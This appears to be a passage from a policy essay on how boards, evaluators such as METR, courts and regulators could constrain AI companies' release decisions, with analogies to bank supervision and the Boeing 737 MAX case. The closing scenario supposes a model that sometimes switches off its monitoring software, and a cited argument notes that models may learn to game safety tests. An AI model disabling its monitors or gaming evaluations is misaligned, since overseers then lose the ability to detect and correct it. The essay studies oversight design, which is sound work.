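The prospect of such an order affects whether a committee will refuse. In the blocking rule, s is the chance that a refusal stands. In the original figures, blocking gains 5 if the refusal stands and the conflict subtracts 3 either way, so the committee blocks only if s is more than 3/5. If managers are certain to ignore the refusal, the committee will therefore block only if a judge is more than 60% likely to stop them in time.

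Private claimants may also have to post a bond to compensate the company if the court should not have granted the injunction. If a model would earn $5 million a day, a 90-day delay could cost the company $450 million. Few donors or shareholders would risk that much, and the Foundation might hesitate too. California exempts public officials from this requirement, which gives its attorney general a considerable advantage.

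If a company runs a model on its own servers, a judge can still order it to withdraw the model weeks after release, although this will not undo the harm already done. If the company has published the model's weights, anyone may have copied them, and no order can bring them back. An order also comes too late for a dangerous internal test that ends before the hearing.

The wording of a right matters a great deal in an emergency. A judge with one day to decide cannot work out whether a model is dangerous, and will hear respectable experts on both sides. But if a contract forbids any release without the committee's written approval, the judge only has to check whether that approval exists.

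## Proposed structural remedies

A rule that no model may be released without written approval gives a judge something simple to check, but it achieves little if the approvers have not heard of a danger or depend on the managers they oversee. Reformers therefore want to change how companies divide power internally and to give outsiders more access and authority. Dario Amodei, an executive whose own company would have to obey the new rules, wrote in November 2026 that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, treats that line as conclusive.

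### A legally required safety committee

Fan and Nguyen want American states to amend their corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. The committee would have three independent directors, all AI safety experts from universities, laboratories or companies. It would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and consult experts inside and outside the company. Fan and Nguyen model it on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies.

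The proposal addresses the lack of expertise among Anthropic's trustees and several of OpenAI's directors. It would also apply to companies that never chose an unusual governance structure, although a legislature would have to extend it beyond start-ups to cover Google or Meta. Fan and Nguyen concede that it would use money young companies need to build models, but they think the danger justifies the expense.

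The bigger difficulty is that the committee can only make recommendations to the board. The proposal gives it no power to stop a release, so three experts on a board of nine would be outvoted whenever the other six disagreed. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) already has more formal power.

Management could also look for agreeable experts. Fan and Nguyen suggest listing candidates on the website of the National Venture Capital Association, whose members invest in start-ups. Because a company follows the corporate law of the state where it is incorporated, a founder with enough votes could also move it to a state without the rule, as Musk moved SpaceX from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A federal law would prevent that. If a board now has no safety committee, the proposal would at least produce minutes, which shareholders in Delaware companies can still inspect.

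### Protecting safety staff from dismissal

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes directly protecting the people who test the models, since a committee depends on them. At OpenAI in 2024, the Preparedness Team assessed dangerous capabilities and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to alert the company's leaders and directors. The chief executive appointed that group after consulting the board. To check him, the directors thus relied on information from people he had chosen.

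Caputo proposes modeling AI companies' safety teams on independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. Fed governors serve staggered 14-year terms, a president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed does not depend on Congress for funding. An AI company could have its board ratify appointments to the safety teams, limit management's power to dismiss their members, and pay them from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth.

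Such a fund would be affordable. Suppose a team of 40 costs $60 million a year and the fund earns 4%. The fund would need $1.5 billion, which is less than 0.2% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. It would have to hold assets other than OpenAI's shares, or the team's pay would still rise and fall with the company's value.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it says was a serious breach of its rules on sensitive information. Protection from removal without good reason would have made a difference only if somebody other than management had judged the company's reason. The SSC or an outside arbitrator could judge it, but either would need to see the evidence that OpenAI has kept private.

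Caputo accepts that independent teams would slow decisions and use resources that could go into useful products. He also notes that American courts have become less willing to accept independent agencies as a limit on executive power. A more practical worry for a company is that management can take away protected staff's influence without dismissing them, by giving their work to another team, cutting their computing power or no longer inviting them to meetings. A rule against dismissal would not have kept the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems, because they resigned in May 2024.

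### Separate boards, recorded approval and new share terms

Three further remedies are inferred from OpenAI's record, not taken from any one author's plan. The simplest is to let only one or two of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, so that most of those voting on a dispute would not be judging their own earlier decisions. The Foundation would also need its own lawyer and a few technical staff, whose pay and promotion the SSC would control.

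Separate directors could follow the business by observing the PBC's meetings, as Zico Kolter does, but this would not work if executives settled important questions beforehand. Management could also still influence who joined the Foundation's board. Having separate directors makes a conflict of loyalties less likely, but it does not make those directors willing to oppose management.

A second change would require the committee's recorded approval before every release, so that no release could go ahead while the committee had not responded. The record would list the tests the committee had seen, any that were missing, and what management had wanted. The requirement would also have to cover internal use and the start of large training runs, because the present wording is unclear about both. OpenAI could build the rule into its software, so that engineers could not deploy a model without the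 committee's electronic signature.

A company would need a faster route for small changes so that a part-time committee didn't hold up harmless updates. Management would then have a reason to call a large change small. ChatGPT, for example, was first released as a "research preview". The committee would therefore have to decide which route to use for each model and check a sample of the releases that went through the faster one.

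The last change concerns the mass resignation threat that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Under the signing rule, an employee backs the ousted chief executive when A, the company's value with that person back, exceeds qB, its value under a successor multiplied by its chance of survival. Suppose that employees who stay receive a guaranteed payment F if the company collapses. They now sign only when

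A > qB + (1 − q)F.

With the earlier figures of A = 6, B = 10 and q = 0.5, a guarantee of F = 3 raises the right side from 5 to 6.5, which exceeds A, so the employee no longer signs. As more employees stay, q rises, so a modest guarantee could have a large effect.

The money to guarantee employees' shares would have to be held outside the company, because a collapsed company can't pay. If the shares would be worth $100 billion under a successor, a 30% guarantee would cover $30 billion. A cheaper version would promise that a leadership dispute could not cancel a planned share sale. Such a cancellation was one of the main fears of OpenAI's staff in 2023.

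Penalties for leaving would cost even less, but they would also punish people who resign in protest over safety. OpenAI's exit terms once let it cancel the vested equity of departing staff who refused to promise not to criticise it. It dropped those terms in May 2024 after a public outcry. California also voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Management could omit any such penalties from the next grant of shares unless changing them required the Foundation's consent, and a partner as rich as Microsoft could offer the staff more.

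### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a permanent outside team employee-like access. The team would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company follows the practices it claims (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. The other four are risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities.

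Embedded evaluators would make overseers less dependent on what managers choose to report. An outsider reading OpenAI's internal alerts in May 2026 might have asked why agents in a supposedly closed test were reaching the internet.

Anthropic began the experiment in October with METR, the nonprofit that studied the Hugging Face incident. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish.

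METR soon showed that it would contradict a company that gave it access. In early November it published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on internal data and interviews gathered over about 11 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

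METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, perhaps even a safety one, but the public still has to decide whom to trust without seeing the evidence.

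OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. A law could make METR's access irrevocable, but it would not remove these social ties.

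Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even a fully independent evaluator would have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may also have learned to do well on the available tests. An evaluator can therefore confirm that a company ran a test without knowing whether the results are informative.

If the evaluators became troublesome, management could have lawyers run an investigation and claim privilege over it, or call an awkward finding a trade secret. Evaluators who have the same access as the company's risk staff will also miss whatever those staff miss. Evaluators can't stop anything themselves, so their findings help only if a committee, a regulator or the public can act on them.

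### What bank examiners have achieved

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Research on bank supervision suggests that it reduces risk. Federal Reserve supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each district, so a bank that is among the largest in its district gets more attention than a similar bank in a district with larger ones. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares such banks and finds that those with more attention had less risky loan portfolios and less volatile results, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

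That is evidence against the idea that close oversight must severely harm a business. But it measures hours of attention, not the effect of a permanent on-site presence. Bank supervisors can also order changes, which METR can't.

The choice of examiner also matters. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Under identical rules, federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. A company that could choose between two evaluators would have good reason to prefer the more lenient one.

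Inspectors may grow close to the people they see every day. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, has long limited how many years they may stay at one site. Even examiners who find problems may fail to insist on a remedy. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had been slow to make the bank fix the problems they had found.

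### Assigning and paying the evaluators

The Gujarat experiment suggests that evaluators will report more honestly if the company neither picks nor pays them. Anthropic proposed part of this reform in June 2026. The Decoder reports that the framework would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would include a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop companies from choosing a lenient one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that governments and industry should make sure evaluators have funding.

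A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they evaluate. Anthropic's own practice does not yet meet that standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for embedded evaluation, and that the two already run a joint business group. METR comes closer to the standard because donors fund it, although companies have given it free use of their models.

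A common fund, which every developer pays into by law, would stop developers from paying their evaluators directly. Deciding who runs the fund is harder. If the industry appoints the body that rates evaluators, companies can favour lenient evaluators through that body instead of hiring them individually. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a developer's blueprint for legislation, points out that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private market of assessors. Management could still make any evaluator's work slow and unpleasant by arguing over each request for access.

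### A government power to stop training

Unlike the remedies discussed so far, Amodei's November plan would not leave the final decision with the company or one of its own bodies. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives a full account in Japanese. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. A government agency, or a third party it approves, would test and audit them. The authorities could use a defined procedure to block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk or fell short of the safety standard for its capabilities.

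This would fill the largest gap in existing rights, because the SSC's power to halt anything but a release is uncertain and the EU's AI Act exempts much internal testing. The plan would also make a company wait about 60 to 90 days, which the agency could extend, before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. A fixed wait is harder to dispute than a judgment about risk, and it gives overseers time to study a model before it contributes to its successor.

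How much such a law constrains management depends on its details. Under the blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, a federal body must evaluate models before release, but it cannot block them, and developers may release a model if the body misses its deadline. If the body could evaluate ten models a year and companies submitted fifteen, a third would be released without evaluation. Management could therefore avoid some evaluations by submitting more models, without hiding anything.

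The legal test for blocking a model matters just as much. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, recounts that Nathan Calvin criticized a draft Anthropic bill that leaked before the November essay. He thought it would set "an enormously high bar" for the government to stop a model and would override significant parts of state law. Amodei replied with a list of costly choices Anthropic had made, including supporting California's SB 53 and delaying its Mythos model. The November plan leaves the states more authority, since it treats federal rules as a minimum in most areas.

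Companies could also comply with the risk assessment requirement only on paper. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a report that Meta or xAI could not easily game, and notes that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 separate from its usual safety policy. Penalties would have to be large to deter this. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June proposal ties them to worldwide revenue and raises them for repeated violations.

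Some critics want a much stricter law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban would leave management less room to bargain over each model, but someone would still have to decide which systems it covered.

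### Regulatory capture and the Boeing case

Other critics think the plan would serve the companies it is meant to restrain. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules only companies with "armies of lawyers" can afford would let the leading laboratories shut out competitors. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, relays both points. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues express a milder form of the concern, advising against any new regulatory apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies.

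The plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, where computing power costs far more than lawyers, which weakens the charge that the rules would shut out competitors. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) also accepts that obeying federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law, a protection that an industry seeking shelter would usually want. But the rules would start to apply to a small company as it approached the frontier, just when it became a serious rival, and the leaked bill shows that the details can change in the incumbents' favour.

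Le Pogam's complaint about the officials has more historical support. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees certify much of their companies' aircraft on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX to the company, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the delegated unit, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

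The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX cites a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the responding Boeing employees with delegated authority reported undue pressure from the company. These employees had a public duty, but Boeing paid them. Several knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the flight control system later involved in both crashes activated, a delay the pilot called catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA.

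In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each member of the company units that do certification work on its behalf, and barred companies from interfering with them. An embedded evaluator on an AI lab's payroll would be in much the same position as the Boeing employees authorised to do this work. That is a good reason to decide who pays evaluators before giving them legal duties.

The FAA has since enforced a simpler requirement. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, it limited production to 38 aircraft a month and kept that limit until October 2025. Officials can check compliance with such a limit by counting aircraft, even if they cannot match a company's engineers on technical judgments. At an AI company, it would be similarly easy to verify that a mandatory waiting period had passed or that a required signature had been obtained.

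In other respects AI will be harder to supervise than aircraft or banks. Certifying the 737 MAX took about five years, whereas Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, 2026. Aviation engineers largely agree on how to test a wing, and bank examiners have long experience of bad loans, but researchers still dispute what counts as a safe result for an AI model. AI companies also regard much of the relevant evidence as their most valuable secret. A government agency could examine this evidence under a legal duty of confidentiality and act on it without publishing anything, which gives it an advantage over METR.

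### Licences, public directors and special shares

With a power to block, the government must act to stop a company, whereas under licensing the company must get permission before it builds frontier models. In his May 2023 Senate testimony, Altman recommended an agency that could grant and withdraw such licences. McDonnell and Rozenshtein discuss a version in which a federal regulator charters AI developers, sets the governance rules they must follow and can revoke the charter of any developer that behaves unsafely.

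A charter could impose most of the internal remedies at once, including on companies like xAI whose founders would never accept them voluntarily. It is also the proposal most open to the charge of capture, since companies that already hold charters would have an interest in making them hard to get. McDonnell and Rozenshtein observe that a company might leave the country to avoid the requirement. A regulator might also hesitate to revoke the charter of a company on which millions of businesses rely, and management would know that. Smaller penalties, such as a ban on new training runs, would be more credible threats.

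McDonnell and Rozenshtein also suggest that the government could appoint one or a few directors, but not a majority, or appoint non-voting observers. A public director would hear about plans early and could object to them at board meetings. But a single director could delay little, and executives could hold the real discussion elsewhere. McDonnell and Rozenshtein mention employees and AI safety organisations as other possible sources of directors, which would keep the government in power from controlling all of these appointments.

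A special share, often called a golden share, gives its holder a veto over listed decisions. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point to a proposal to give bank regulators such shares in the most important banks. The US government acquired one in US Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at an Illinois plant after the administration threatened to use its rights, the Wall Street Journal reported.

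The share was effective against management there without a lawsuit. But the government used it to protect jobs at one plant, and it could just as easily use a share in an AI company for political or military purposes. McDonnell and Rozenshtein themselves warn that governments in an arms race might become the most dangerous actors. Limiting the veto to a list of safety decisions, and publishing reasons for each veto, would reduce the danger. But it would also give management a reason to describe a decision as one that isn't on the list.

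### A four-week delay, step by step

Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model in two weeks, and a test shows that the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) wants a four-week delay to repair and retest the model. The chief executive thinks the fault is rare and expects a competitor to launch first.

Under today's arrangement, the SSC can learn of the result only from management, an employee or a PBC board meeting that Kolter observes. It can then order the halt, which takes three votes if its four members from late 2025 still serve alongside Paul Christiano. If the PBC went ahead anyway, the Foundation or the attorney general would have to get an emergency court order within days.

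The combined package would include recorded approval, separate boards with their own staff and counsel, protected safety teams, and the share guarantee. An outside body would assign and pay an embedded evaluator, and a regulator could block the model. Evaluation results would reach the committee through its own staff and the evaluator as well as through management. The committee could stop a release by withholding its signature, because the release software would not run without it.

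| Step | Where it could fail today | Where it could fail under the package |
|---|---|---|
| The committee learns of the result in time | Management reports it late or calls it minor | Staff and evaluator disagree about what the test means |
| A majority wants the delay | Members fear the reaction of staff and investors | Members trust the chief executive's lower estimate of the risk |
| The decision survives inside the company | Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also direct the PBC and may side with it | Management has influenced the choice of the separate directors |
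| The release waits | The contract proves unclear, or no judge acts in time | Management calls the release a limited preview, and the regulator is slow or under political pressure |

One reform alone would do little, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the four steps now have success rates of 60%, 80%, 70% and 80%, each given that the earlier ones succeeded, the delay happens 27% of the time. Better information alone, which raises the first figure to 90%, increases the total to only 40%. If the package raises the four figures to 90%, 90%, 90% and 95%, the total is 69%, and management still gets its way in almost a third of cases.

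Even if the SSC succeeds in delaying a release, a competitor could launch a model with the same fault in the second week. The delay would then have protected only OpenAI's users, and the chief executive would have a stronger argument against the next delay. Of the measures in the package, only the regulator's power to block releases could restrain both companies.
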